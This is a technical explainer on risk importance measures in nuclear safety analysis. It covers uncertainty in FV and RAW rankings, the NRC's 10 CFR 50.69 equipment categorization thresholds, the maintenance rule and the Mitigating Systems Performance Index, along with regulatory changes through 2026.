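Even a perfect calculation has uncertain inputs. Suppose the valve's failure probability is really 0.0001, ten times the estimate, and each pump fails half as often as expected. The cut set {V} then has a probability of 0.0001, and {A, B} has a probability of 0.00005. The valve's FV rises from 0.048 to 0.67 and the pumps' falls from 0.952 to 0.33, which reverses their ranking. The valve still ranks first by RAW because it has no backup, regardless of the failure probabilities.

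Borgonovo's *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model Elements* (2008) reports the same contrast in a model of a major coolant leak at the Advanced Test Reactor. This version of the model had 44 basic events and 289 minimal cut sets. Borgonovo replaced each fixed probability with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, and set its 95th percentile at ten times its median. He then drew 4,096 sets of values and recalculated FV and RAW for each set.

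The events at the top and bottom of the RAW ranking stayed there in every trial, though some in the middle changed places. No event's FV rank was certain, and the event that ranked first in the ordinary calculation had a 28 to 46 percent chance of ranking below each of six others.

Borgonovo also sorted the events into categories, using boundaries of 10 for RAW and 0.05 for FV. For eight events, the most frequent category across the trials differed from the one in the ordinary calculation, and in all eight cases it was less significant. For example, one event had an FV of 0.062 in the ordinary calculation, but its FV was below 0.05 in 73 percent of the trials.

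This is less serious than it looks, because the ordinary calculation uses mean probabilities, and a few very high values pull up the mean of a skewed distribution. Values drawn from a lognormal distribution as wide as these fall below the mean about 76 percent of the time. When Borgonovo sorted the events by their average FV and RAW across all the trials, only two changed category. A manager concerned with average risk can therefore keep the ordinary categories. The trials still help identify components near a category boundary, where better failure data could change the decision.

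Uncertainty can also change the average itself. Estimates for identical pumps come from the same failure records, so if the estimate is too low for one, it is too low for the other. Suppose pumps of a certain make fail with a probability of either 0.005 or 0.015, and both figures are equally likely. The mean is 0.01, and squaring it gives a probability of 0.0001 that two such pumps fail together. The true average is (0.000025 + 0.000225) ÷ 2 = 0.000125, which is 25% higher. The two results differ even if the pumps never fail from a shared cause, because both pumps have the same unknown failure probability. For a system made of just these two pumps, the RAW of either one falls from 100 to 80.

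Borgonovo and Smith propose a version of RAW that accounts for uncertainty in the event probabilities by dividing the average risk with a component failed by the average risk overall. They tested it on a model of a NASA lunar mission with 872 basic events, using 10,000 trials. When they sampled each probability separately, the new measure agreed with ordinary RAW. When identical components shared a sampled value, the two measures diverged, and one event's importance rose from 10.6 to 15.9.

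The 51 events that could each end the mission alone stayed tied for first place. Another 479 events had no effect on the risk under either measure. Of the 342 in between, 322 changed rank, by 13 places on average. A shift of that size matters little in the middle of a long list, but it can change how a plant treats a component near a threshold.

The Electric Power Research Institute, the American nuclear industry's research organization, studied whether uncertain inputs undermine the sorting of equipment into categories. According to NEI, the institute found that importance measures deal with this uncertainty adequately when analysts combine them with a minimum set of sensitivity studies, in which they rerun the model with, for example, higher or lower probabilities of human error. NEI gives no figures for how many components changed category. The finding is compatible with Borgonovo's results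 because it supports using importance measures together with the extra runs and does not support relying on one ranking.

### Dependent events and changing systems

Events can also depend on each other without sharing a cause. For example, an operator may be more likely to make a mistake after one equipment failure than after another. Software can represent this with a separate basic event for each situation, but the analyst then has to set all of these events to certain when calculating the RAW of the mistake. Setting only one gives too low a figure. The probabilities of some events also limit one another. If a plant spends ten times as long in one operating mode, it must spend less time in the others, so a sensitivity calculation has to adjust the time spent in every mode. Bäckström and colleagues note that FV calculated from cut sets omits this adjustment, while the fractional contribution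 can include it.

Ordinary fault trees also do not represent time. A crew may repair the first pump before the second fails, or a tank may hold enough water for several hours without any pump. RiskSpectrum's I&AB method accounts for repairs and such grace periods. It still breaks the fault tree into minimal cut sets, but it models each one as a small system that changes over time, so the value of a cut set is no longer the product of its members' probabilities. *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* explains that the program therefore cannot apply the ordinary cutoff while it generates the list of cut sets, and has to combine truncation with the new calculation.

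Some systems are too complicated to describe with cut sets. Analysts can still simulate them with a component unavailable to obtain RAW, and with its failures disabled to obtain RRW. They can't calculate the cut-set version of FV, because there are no cut sets to add up.

Machine learning may offer a faster approximation. Xiao and Chen (2024), in *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation*, trained a graph neural network, a model designed for data about connected items, to predict FV. Experts first drew a diagram of which basic events influence one another, so the method does not assume independence. The data came from 620 RiskSpectrum calculations for two small nuclear safety systems. The network produced a prediction within milliseconds, compared with about two minutes for a doctoral student working by hand.

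The graph neural network's predictions explained 97.9 percent of the variation in FV according to one set of results in the paper, and 88.3 percent according to another passage. A simpler neural network without the graph structure scored almost the same as the higher figure. Both scores depend mostly on events with a large FV and can hide serious errors for events with a small FV. In one example, the graph network put the events in the right order but predicted an FV of 0.00199 for a common-cause failure of two pumps, about a hundred times the correct value of 0.0000202. For two electrical supplies, its predictions were more than 500 times too high. Xiao and Chen acknowledge that training on only two systems limits how well the network can handle others.

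## Sorting nuclear plant equipment with the NRC's thresholds

A plant owner with dependable importance values still has to decide how high a value makes a piece of equipment important. American reactor owners can use fixed thresholds, mainly an FV of 0.005 and a RAW of 2, under a voluntary federal rule called 10 CFR 50.69. An owner who adopts the rule sorts equipment by its importance to safety and can then drop some burdensome requirements for the least important equipment.

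The industry guideline NEI 00-04 describes the sorting step by step. The NRC accepted it for trial use in Regulatory Guide 1.201 (2006), but warned that owners must check whether its worked examples apply to their own plants. Owners may propose other methods, which NRC staff judge against the rule.

### How the rule came about

The NRC's older regulations take little explicit account of probability. They list accidents that a plant must be able to withstand, and they label the equipment needed for this "safety-related". That equipment must receive special treatment beyond ordinary industrial practice. *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), the notice in which the NRC adopted the new rule, gives examples of this treatment, including particular examination techniques, testing strategies, documentation, staff qualifications and independent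 oversight.

Risk assessments showed that the label was an unreliable guide to importance. According to NEI, some equipment that is important in the official list of accidents matters little to safety overall, while other equipment that plays no part in those accidents is important to safety.

In March 1996, before there was a general rule, the operator of the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant in Texas, asked the NRC to let it adjust quality assurance for safety-related equipment according to risk. The NRC agreed in November 1997. The operator judged many components to be of low significance, but the savings were disappointing because replacement parts still had to meet separate requirements for earthquakes, harsh environments and pressure equipment. In July 1999 the operator asked for exemptions from many of those requirements, and the NRC approved them in August 2001.

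The NRC called the experience at South Texas a principal factor in its decision that some rules had to change. Sorting equipment correctly had achieved little there while most requirements still depended on the old label.

### Four classes of equipment

The rule keeps the old label and adds a judgment of safety significance, which gives four risk-informed safety classes, or RISC for short.

| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
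|---|---|---|
| **Safety-significant** | RISC-1 | RISC-2 |
| **Low significance** | RISC-3 | RISC-4 |

Owners benefit mainly from RISC-3 equipment, for which the rule replaces the special treatment requirements with a few general ones. The equipment must stay in the plant and be able to do its job in the accidents the plant must withstand, but the owner needs only "reasonable confidence" that it will, a lower standard than before. A pump in RISC-3 might keep the same design and duty but require less paperwork for each spare part.

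RISC-2 contains equipment that the old rules largely left out but that the risk assessment relies on. The owner has to monitor this equipment and make sure it performs as well as the assessment assumes. RISC-1 equipment keeps its special treatment, and RISC-4 equipment gets no new requirements.

An owner can choose which systems to sort and when, but must sort each chosen system completely. Sorting only some of a system's components could miss a function that depends on several components.

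### The screening thresholds

The screening starts with a PRA of internal events, such as equipment breakdowns and pipe breaks, while the reactor is at full power. This is the only PRA that every owner must have. Analysts calculate importance for both CDF and LERF. A component becomes a candidate for the safety-significant class if it meets any of these conditions:

- its FV, added up over all its basic events and the common-cause events that include it, is above 0.005
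- the highest RAW of any of its own basic events is above 2
- the highest RAW of any common-cause event that includes it is above 20

As with pump A's two ways of failing, the FV values add up but the RAW values do not.

NEI illustrates the thresholds with valve A, which can fail together with two other valves, B and C. The last column below gives the probability that each pair of FV and RAW values implies, calculated as FV ÷ (RAW − 1 + FV). This column is not in NEI's example.

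| Basic event | FV | RAW | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails to open | 0.002 | 1.7 | 0.003 |
| A fails to remain closed | 0.00002 | 1.1 | 0.0002 |
| A is closed for maintenance | 0.0035 | 1.7 | 0.005 |
| A, B and C all fail to open | 0.004 | 54 | 0.00008 |
| A and B fail to open | 0.0007 | 5.6 | 0.0002 |
| A and C fail to open | 0.0006 | 4.9 | 0.0002 |

The FV values add up to 0.01082, more than twice the threshold of 0.005, although no single event reaches it. The highest RAW for A's own events is 1.7, below the threshold of 2, because B and C can usually take over when A is unavailable. Losing all three valves to the common-cause event multiplies the risk by 54, above the threshold of 20. Valve A is therefore a candidate on two grounds. B and C are also candidates, because the common-cause event includes them.

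If valve A is a candidate, so is the function it supports, such as supplying cooling water, and every component that supports this function starts out as safety-significant. The owner can then look for exceptions, such as a valve locked open, which has no credible way to stop the flow, or a small drain line that might not divert enough water to matter. These components can move to the low class if a further review supports the change.

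If the internal events PRA puts a candidate component in the safety-significant class, the expert panel that reviews the results cannot simply remove it from that class. The panel has more freedom to do so if only a fire or earthquake PRA, or one of the sensitivity studies, put it there.

### When a component stays below the thresholds

Before analysts assign a component below all three thresholds to the low class, they rerun the model with different inputs. They set all the human error probabilities to their 95th percentile and then to their 5th, do the same with the common-cause failure probabilities, and finally assume that no equipment is ever out of service for maintenance.

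These changes can show that an assumption made a component look less important than it is. Suppose a backup pump matters only after an operator has made a certain mistake, so that every cut set containing the pump also contains the mistake. If the pump's FV is 0.002, using a high estimate for the mistake's probability that is three times the normal one raises the FV to about 0.006, provided the rest of the risk hardly changes. That puts the pump above the threshold, and the panel has to consider why.

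Common-cause failures that dominate the risk reduce the FV and RAW of everything else, as they did for the two pumps in the cooling system. Lowering their probabilities shows how the other components would rank if the estimates were too high.

### Fires, earthquakes and other hazards

Analysts repeat the screening for fires, earthquakes, other external hazards such as floods and high winds, and accidents during shutdown. They keep these results separate at first because the risk estimates tend to be more pessimistic than those for internal events, and combining them would distort the ranking of other equipment.

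They then combine the results, weighting each hazard by its share of the total CDF:

Combined FV = sum of (FV × CDF) for all hazards ÷ total CDF

Combined RAW = 1 + sum of ((RAW − 1) × CDF) for all hazards ÷ total CDF

The following figures are for an invented component that fails once in 200 demands.

| Hazard | CDF per year | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 1.4 |
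| Fire | 0.000008 | 0.008 | 2.6 |
| Earthquake | 0.000002 | 0 | 1 |
| Combined | 0.00002 | 0.0042 | 1.84 |

The component is above both thresholds for fire but below both in the combined result. The panel may put it in the low class if the rest of the evidence supports this. If the fire and internal events results were swapped, the component would remain safety-significant, because the combined result cannot override a result from the internal events PRA.

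The weighting brings back some of the distortion that separate screening avoids. If the earthquake estimate were 0.0001 per year, fifty times as high, the combined FV would fall to 0.0007, even though the component and the fire risk were unchanged. Before relying on a low combined value, a panel should know which hazard dominates the total and how pessimistic its risk estimate is.

Some plants have no PRA for fires or earthquakes. Their owners can use simpler screening methods, but these give no importance values, so the equipment that the screening relies on has to stay in the safety-significant class. A PRA might show that a barrier against tornado debris matters little at a site with few tornadoes, but a screening method would keep the barrier in the safety-significant class at any site. Owners therefore have a financial reason to build better risk models, which may let them relax requirements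 for more equipment.

### Counting what is left

Safety-related equipment that still looks unimportant goes through a defense-in-depth review. Defense in depth means having several layers of protection, so that safety never depends on just one. The reviewers assume that a component is unavailable, along with any identical low-ranked backups in the same system, and count the remaining ways to prevent core damage. The more often an accident is likely to begin, the more protection must remain.

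| How often the event occurs | Example | Protection that must remain |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 years | Reactor trip | Three different trains, or two systems with internal backups |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Loss of grid power | One train and one system with internal backups |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Loss of one safety-related DC power supply | Two different trains |
| Less than once in 1,000 years | Large loss of coolant | One automatic system with internal backups |

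A train here is a set of equipment that can perform the function by itself. NEI gives the example of the low-pressure core spray pumps in a boiling water reactor, which pour water into the reactor after a large leak. If these pumps are unavailable, an automatic injection system with at least two trains can still supply water. That is enough for an event this rare, so the review confirms the low ranking for large leaks. The reviewers then repeat the count for each other event in which the pumps have a role.

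A similar set of questions covers the containment. One is whether the equipment is the only means of keeping the containment intact long after core damage. Neither CDF nor LERF includes late containment failure, so a component could have an FV of zero for both and still be essential to preventing it.

Importance measures neglect groups of components, and the count helps make up for this because reviewers remove identical low-ranked backups together. It works less well for backups of different kinds, because reviewers assessing one component may count other systems as remaining protection even if those systems are also ranked low. Four different backups could each be ranked low because the other three exist, and the owner could then relax the requirements for all four.

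### Relaxing everything at once

The study of aggregate risk is meant to catch such cases. Analysts multiply the failure probabilities of all the low-ranked equipment by the same factor (NEI suggests 3 to 5) and recalculate CDF and LERF. The increase in risk must stay within the limits of Regulatory Guide 1.174, in which the NRC treats an increase in CDF below 0.000001 per year as very small.

Suppose the four different backups match the four pumps in the earlier example. Each fails independently once in a hundred demands and has an FV of 0.001 and a RAW of 1.1. The plant needs them once a year, and its CDF is again 0.00001.

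| Factor applied to all four | Frequency of the accident per year | Increase in plant CDF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000001 | – |
| 3 | 0.00000081 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00000625 | 62% |

The increase is below 0.000001 per year with a factor of 3 and about six times that figure with a factor of 5. Both factors are within the suggested range, so the choice between them could determine how closely the NRC examines the change.

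NEI says that the choice should depend partly on how large an increase the plant's monitoring could detect. It also says that a large group of components is extremely unlikely to deteriorate together, because maintenance staff would notice the additional failures and correct the cause. This argument is reasonable for common equipment that the plant tests often. If a plant has 2,000 similar valves, tests each four times a year and expects one failure per 1,000 tests, it will normally see about 8 failures a year. Tripling the failure rate would produce about 24, an increase that staff would be very unlikely to miss.

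The argument is weaker for small groups. With 200 valves, the expected number of failures a year would be 0.8 at the normal rate and 2.4 at the tripled rate. Even at the tripled rate, there would be a 31 percent chance of no more than one failure in a year. The relaxation is also a shared influence, since it can change how the plant buys, tests and repairs all the low-ranked equipment in the same period.

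The thresholds are a starting point. If the increase in risk calculated in the aggregate study is too large, the analysts can lower the FV threshold, for example to 0.0025, and sort the equipment again.

### The expert panel

A panel of at least five people makes the final decision. Together they must have expertise in plant operations, design engineering, systems engineering, safety analysis and PRA. They aim for consensus, but a simple majority is enough.

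For equipment with a low ranking, the panel considers safety concerns that the model may not cover. It asks whether the emergency procedures rely on an instrument as the only way to carry out a necessary action. It also asks whether a component's failure could start an accident that the analysts left out of the PRA because it seemed too rare. If the panel finds such a concern, it can move the equipment up to the safety-significant class. If it thinks the analysts have represented a component incorrectly, it can send the component back for a new evaluation.

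Safety-related equipment is therefore placed in the low class only if the risk assessment, the defense-in-depth review and the panel all support it. The owner must review the classification at least once every two refueling outages, taking into account changes to the plant and new failure records.

### Where 2 and 0.005 came from

NEI says the thresholds are based on "previously accepted values for similar applications" and does not derive them. It also says the sorting process builds on earlier risk-informed programs for testing and inspecting equipment. The same two numbers appear in a 2000 letter from the NRC's advisory committee, four years before the rule. In the committee's example, a component was of high significance if its FV was above 0.005 and its RAW above 2, if its FV was above 0.1, or if its RAW was above 100. The committee added that other applications used different values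 and that some owners gave more weight to RAW than to FV.

NEI kept the older scheme's thresholds but applied them more strictly. Under NEI's scheme, a component is of high significance if it exceeds either an FV of 0.005 or a RAW of 2, whereas the older scheme required both unless one value was very high. Valve A, with an FV of 0.01082 and a RAW of 1.7 for its own events, would not have been of high significance under the older scheme unless the analyst also considered the common-cause events.

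A RAW of 2 means the risk would double if the equipment failed, and an FV of 0.005 means that half a percent of the risk involves its failure. Both thresholds are round numbers, and neither follows from a limit on acceptable harm.

NEI chose the higher threshold of 20 for common-cause events because they disable two or more trains at once, and because a shared cause makes the second train more likely to fail after the first. Arithmetic supports a figure of about this size. If one of two backups fails and the other is then unavailable one time in nineteen, an event that multiplies the risk by 20 when both are lost multiplies it by about 2 when only one is lost, so the thresholds of 2 and 20 are equivalent. In the cooling system with a shared failure, pump B was unavailable about one time in fifteen after an unexplained failure of pump A, which is close to the one in nineteen assumed here.

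### Which test catches which equipment

The thresholds of 0.005 and 2 may look like two unrelated requirements, but failure probability links them. By the formula that gives RAW from FV, a single basic event reaches a RAW of 2 when

FV = p ÷ (1 − p)

When RAW is at its threshold of 2, FV equals p/(1 − p), where p is the component's failure probability. This matches the FV threshold of 0.005 when p is 0.004975, or about one failure in 200 demands, so the two tests give the same answer at that probability. A component that fails less often can reach the RAW threshold without reaching the FV threshold, and the reverse is true for one that fails more often.

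| Failure probability | FV when RAW is 2 | RAW when FV is 0.005 | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 501 | RAW |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.0 | RAW |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 2.0 | Nearly equal |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 1.1 | FV |

Under the RAW test, a valve that fails once in 100,000 demands becomes a candidate when it accounts for a thousandth of one percent of the risk. This is a very low threshold in FV terms, but it makes sense for equipment that seems unimportant only because it is so reliable. Special treatment may partly explain that reliability, so the analyst should be slow to recommend removing it. RAW must also be calculated carefully, since truncation can remove the small cut sets on which it depends.

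Equipment that fails one time in 20 becomes a candidate through its FV, even though losing it completely would raise the risk by only about a tenth. Valve A is a milder case. Its own events imply that it is unavailable about 0.8 percent of the time, which is above the crossover point. Those events exceed the FV threshold but not the RAW threshold.

An owner would therefore tend to miss unreliable equipment by using only RAW, and reliable equipment with weak backup by using only FV. This is a better reason to use both tests than the history of the thresholds provides.

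### The same ratio at different plants

Like an FV of 0.005, a RAW of 2 represents different amounts of risk at different plants. If the component failed, the CDF would rise by 0.00001 per year at a plant with a baseline CDF of 0.00001 per year, and by 0.0001 per year at a plant with a baseline of 0.0001 per year.

Suppose both plants have a valve that fails once in a thousand demands and would add 0.00003 per year to the CDF if it were certain to fail.

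| | Safer plant | Riskier plant |
|---|---|---|
| CDF per year | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| RAW of the valve | 4 | 1.3 |
| FV of the valve | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Result of the screening | Candidate | Below both thresholds |

The valve does the same harm at both plants, but only the safer plant's owner has to treat it as a candidate. The riskier plant can relax requirements for more equipment because its other risks are so high. If its owner reduced those risks enough to bring the CDF down to 0.00001, the valve would become a candidate there too, which an owner could reasonably see as a penalty for improving safety.

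The NRC's advisory committee said in its letter that the choice of criteria was somewhat arbitrary and called the relationship of these choices to CDF and LERF "unknown". The NRC objected to uniform cutoffs for a similar reason in Regulatory Guide 1.174, but accepted NEI's uniform thresholds as a screening method.

Fixed ratios, however, are less sensitive to errors that affect the whole model equally. If an analyst overestimates the frequency of every initiating event by a factor of three, the baseline risk and the risk with the valve failed are both three times too high, and RAW does not change. With an absolute threshold, the same error would wrongly classify more equipment as significant. Ratios also help an owner decide where to direct attention within one plant. At a very safe plant, an absolute threshold of 0.00001 per year might leave few components in the safety-significant class,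 even though the plant is safe partly because its owner takes good care of the components left out.

The strongest defense of the ratios is that they are not the only check. The aggregate study compares the total increase in risk with absolute limits, which would expose a riskier plant that had relaxed requirements too much. However, this protection is only as good as the factor of 3 to 5, and the riskier plant's owner may have used the thresholds to relax requirements on a great deal of equipment before anyone checks the total. That owner would do better to also calculate the absolute increase in risk for components just below the thresholds.

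The committee's answer was to rely on the panel, provided its members fully understood the limits of the method. It wanted them to see sensitivity studies, the results of alternative approaches, and the effect of both on CDF and LERF. NEI adopted much of this advice. Panel members receive training in how to interpret importance measures, and they see the sensitivity results and the defense-in-depth review. However, NEI's minimum information for the panel does not include a ranking by another method, such as top event prevention analysis, which would show how far the result depends on the choice of FV and RAW.

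### The rule in late 2026

The rule, 10 CFR 50.69, remained in place in late 2026 while the NRC was rewriting many of the regulations around it. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to revise its rules wholesale. That December, the NRC (2025) proposed adopting a newer electrical engineering standard and included a small conforming amendment to 10 CFR 50.69.

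The NRC (2026) announced a much larger package for reactor licensing on July 1. Two of the main provisions listed in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* apply ideas similar to those in 10 CFR 50.69 elsewhere, though none of those listed changes that rule itself. Owners could use risk calculations to show that a change to a plant causes no more than a minimal increase in accidents or malfunctions. Applicants who meet certain conditions could also use new quality assurance criteria that would match the requirements for each piece of equipment to its contribution to safety and risk, much as South Texas had requested thirty years earlier.

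Another package followed in September. The changes listed in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) include a more risk-informed approach to earthquake design but nothing on 10 CFR 50.69. Both packages were still proposals in late October, when the NRC completed a separate rule that lets license applicants use evidence from government reactor demonstrations. According to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (Hale, 2026), that rule was the first major change to the reactor regulations finalized under the order.

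## Using importance in maintenance, inspection and new reactor rules

Under 10 CFR 50.69, an owner can relax the requirements for equipment that ranks low in importance. Owners also use importance measures to decide which equipment's performance to watch most closely, and the NRC uses them to judge how much risk a plant's breakdowns and repairs have added. A wrong ranking is less harmful in these two tasks because the equipment's ongoing performance record can reveal the mistake.

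### Finding the equipment to watch

The maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, took effect in July 1996, five years after the NRC published it. It applies to every operating reactor, whereas 10 CFR 50.69 is voluntary. Owners must monitor their equipment against goals they set and take corrective action when it falls short. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), known as NUMARC 93-01, describes one acceptable way to comply.

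Under the guideline, owners set risk criteria and use them to decide which equipment is "risk significant". An owner who uses a PRA for this applies three tests to the CDF. The last column shows the results for the two-pump system, with every loss of cooling treated as core damage.

| Test | Threshold | Components that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| RRW | Above 1.005 | V, A and B |
| Leading cut sets | In the largest cut sets that together make up about 90% of CDF | A and B |
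| RAW | At least 2 | V, A and B |

An RRW of 1.005 is equivalent to an FV of almost 0.005, so the first and third tests use nearly the same thresholds as 10 CFR 50.69. The cut-set test is additional, and in this system it misses the valve because the cut set {A, B} alone makes up 95 percent of the risk, so the analyst stops before reaching {V}.

An older study for the NRC found that ranking maintenance work by cut sets or by risk reduction gave similar results if analysts used appropriate criteria. Here, raising the cut-set threshold from 90 to 96 percent would include the valve. The Nuclear Energy Institute expects each test to identify a different set of equipment and tells owners to use all three.

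Owners can also apply RRW by calculating how much the risk would fall if each component were perfect, ranking the reductions from largest to smallest, and selecting components until they cover 99 percent of the sum. The two pumps contribute 49 percent each and the valve 2 percent, so all three qualify again.

In a large plant, the two versions of the RRW test can give different results. Suppose 200 components could each lower the CDF by 0.1 percent and no others could lower it. Under the 99 percent rule, 198 of them would qualify, but none would have an RRW above 1.005. In both versions, the analyst first removes operator errors and initiating events, because the test is meant to guide maintenance.

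Equipment that meets a test goes to a panel of people who know the plant's PRA, operations and maintenance. The panel decides on the final list and compensates for weaknesses in the model, such as truncation and very large cut sets that overshadow the rest. It must also look beyond core damage, because under the guideline it is equally important to identify both equipment that prevents containment failure, such as the containment sprays, and the valves that separate the reactor coolant from low-pressure pipes outside the containment.

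The panel can treat a component's failure modes differently from one another. For example, blowdown valves, which drain water from a plant's steam generators, have to close in an accident. Opening them only keeps the water chemistry right, so a valve that sticks shut matters much less than one that sticks open. The NRC visited nine sites to review early use of the rule and judged expert panels an appropriate and practical way to choose the equipment.

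### What the plant must do next

The owner sets a performance criterion for each risk-significant item based on the item's availability, reliability or physical condition. For example, if the PRA assumes that a system is available 95 percent of the time, the owner can make 95 percent the criterion. Checking performance against the PRA's assumptions also helps keep the ranking current. Valve V has a low RRW only because the model gives it a failure probability of 0.00001, so the ranking is out of date if the valve's record no longer supports that figure.

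Equipment that meets its performance criterion stays in the ordinary preventive maintenance program. If equipment fails to meet its criterion, the owner looks for the cause, corrects it and decides whether the equipment needs a specific goal. Staff then monitor the equipment against that goal until it performs acceptably and return it to the ordinary program.

Owners still have to monitor equipment that ranks low. Standby equipment gets its own criteria whatever its ranking, because a fault in it can stay hidden until a test or an emergency. The four backup pumps in the earlier example, each with a RAW of 1.1 and an RRW of 1.001, would fall below both thresholds. If they were on standby, the maintenance rule would still require their owner to track each pump's failures, so the measures' tendency to miss the importance of a group of backups matters less here than when owners use rankings to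 relax requirements.

For low-ranked equipment that runs all the time, owners usually rely on much blunter, plant-wide measures, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. The guideline compares two plants that cool their condensers with pumps that each supply half the required capacity. Plant A has two pumps and plant B has three. Losing one pump shuts down plant A's reactor, so its owner must find out whether poor maintenance was responsible. Plant B keeps running, and its owner does not have to investigate, even if a second failure of the same type follows a few weeks later. The owner still has a good reason to investigate, because two similar failures close together can be an early sign of a shared cause.

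Since the NRC amended the rule in 1999, owners have also had to assess and manage the risk of maintenance before starting it. RAW suits this task when one component is out of service, but when several are out at once, owners need to calculate their joint effect.

### Converting breakdowns into core damage frequency

Under the maintenance rule, owners judge equipment against their own criteria, but the NRC also wants a figure it can compare across plants. Its Reactor Oversight Process, the program of inspections and performance indicators it has run since 2000, originally included indicators of how long safety systems were out of service. According to the NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*, those indicators used the same thresholds no matter how much a system mattered to risk. A week without a pump therefore counted the same whether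 the plant had three spares or none.

The Mitigating Systems Performance Index replaced them, after a trial at 20 plants that began in 2002. It covers systems such as emergency power, high-pressure injection and long-term heat removal. The NRC's *Mitigating System Performance Index (MSPI)*, a training module, defines it as the sum of two terms for each system:

Downtime term = Birnbaum importance × (actual unavailability − baseline unavailability)

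Failure term = Birnbaum importance × (estimated failure probability − baseline failure probability)

The actual figures come from the last twelve quarters and the baselines from industry experience. Birnbaum importance is the rate at which CDF changes with a probability p, so each term is approximately a change in CDF. An analyst who has only FV can calculate Birnbaum importance as CDF × FV ÷ p. For a system with several trains or components, the analyst adds their terms.

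A hypothetical plant has a CDF of 0.00002 per year. In its PRA, a pump is out for maintenance 1 percent of the time, and this basic event has an FV of 0.02. The event's Birnbaum importance is therefore 0.00002 × 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 0.00004 per year. This example assumes that the pump's failure to start has the same Birnbaum importance.

Over twelve quarters, the reactor runs for 24,000 hours and the pump is out of service for 600 of them, or 2.5 percent. The industry baseline is 1 percent. The downtime term is 0.00004 × 0.015 = 0.0000006 per year.

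The pump also fails to start in 5 of 100 attempts, against a baseline of one failure in 200. Five failures are too few to establish a rate of 5 percent, so the NRC's method combines them with industry experience:

Estimated failure probability = (failures + a) ÷ (attempts + a + b)

Here a and b represent the industry record. Setting a to 1 and b to 199 is like adding 200 earlier attempts with one failure. The estimate is then 6 ÷ 300 = 0.02, which is 0.015 above the baseline, so the failure term is also 0.0000006. The index is 0.0000012 per year.

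| Increase in CDF per year | Color |
|---|---|
| Below 0.000001 | Green |
| 0.000001 to 0.00001 | White |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Yellow |
| Above 0.0001 | Red |

The pump's system is just inside the white band. Either problem alone would have left it green. Good performance can also offset bad, since a pump that beats its baseline contributes a negative term.

### Why the index is absolute

The NRC could have expressed the index as a percentage of the CDF, which would be 6 percent in the example. At a second plant with the same pump and the same record, fires unrelated to the pump might bring the CDF to 0.0001 per year. The extra downtime and failures would add the same amount of risk there, but it would be only 1.2 percent of the CDF. With a 5 percent limit, the NRC would flag the first plant but not the second, even though the second has the higher CDF.

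A percentage would be more lenient at plants where other risks are higher, as the fixed thresholds of 10 CFR 50.69 are. Birnbaum importance avoids this because it doesn't depend on unrelated risks such as fires. An absolute measure also lets the NRC add the risk from downtime to the risk from failures and use the same color scale for the index as for its inspection findings.

The drawback, as with other absolute thresholds, is greater sensitivity to errors that affect the whole model. Overestimating the frequency of every initiating event by a factor of three would move a system that should score 0.0000004 from green to white.

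The NRC also adjusts the index at both extremes. Suppose a pump has a Birnbaum importance of 0.0005 per year, again with 100 attempts and the same industry record. One more failure than expected raises the estimated failure probability by 1 ÷ 300 and the index by 0.0000017, which is enough to turn the system white. A plant with three expected failures in three years will sometimes have four by chance, so the NRC caps the most risk-significant failure's contribution to the index at 0.0000005.

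The opposite problem arises for equipment with many backups. In the four-pump example, the plant needs the pumps once a year and each fails once in a hundred demands, so each has a Birnbaum importance of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.000001 per year. The system would still be green even if one pump were permanently broken. The NRC therefore sets a maximum number of failures, and a system that exceeds it turns white regardless of its calculated index.

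That limit matters because the index adds up separate effects. If all four pumps became ten times as likely to fail, their terms would add up to 0.00000036 per year, well inside green. The actual rise in CDF would be about 0.0001 per year, nearly 280 times as large and on the border between yellow and red. With 100 attempts per pump, there would be about 40 failures instead of the expected 4, so counting failures would reveal the problem even while the index stayed green.

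The NRC recognized this weakness early. Its draft guidance, *Mitigating System Performance Index* (2002), left common-cause failures and multiple concurrent failures to inspectors. The index therefore works best as a measure of ordinary wear in individual components, while inspectors look for failures that involve several components at once.

### The index after the 2026 revision

The NRC has since cut back those inspections. On March 25, 2026, the commissioners voted to scale back the Reactor Oversight Process. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security, the vote reduces baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

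The staff based its case on the industry's record. King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, reported in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that the yearly number of accident precursors, events that meet a set risk threshold, had fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years. Unplanned reactor shutdowns since 2020 had occurred at about half the rate of the program's first five years, while inspection hours had fallen by only 7 percent over the life of the program. King conceded that nobody could calculate exactly how many hours effective oversight needs.

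The commissioners eliminated five procedures for the inspectors stationed at each plant, including one on the effectiveness of maintenance and one for checking the performance data that plants report. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the NRC moved the risk-significant parts of the five into other procedures. The maintenance rule itself did not change, and it is not among the main provisions of the NRC's July licensing proposal or in Hale's list of the changes proposed in September.

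NRC staff also kept the index. They had planned to replace the whole set of performance indicators but dropped the idea after industry representatives said the agency already had the plant data it needed. King said the staff would instead review indicators case by case from January 2026.

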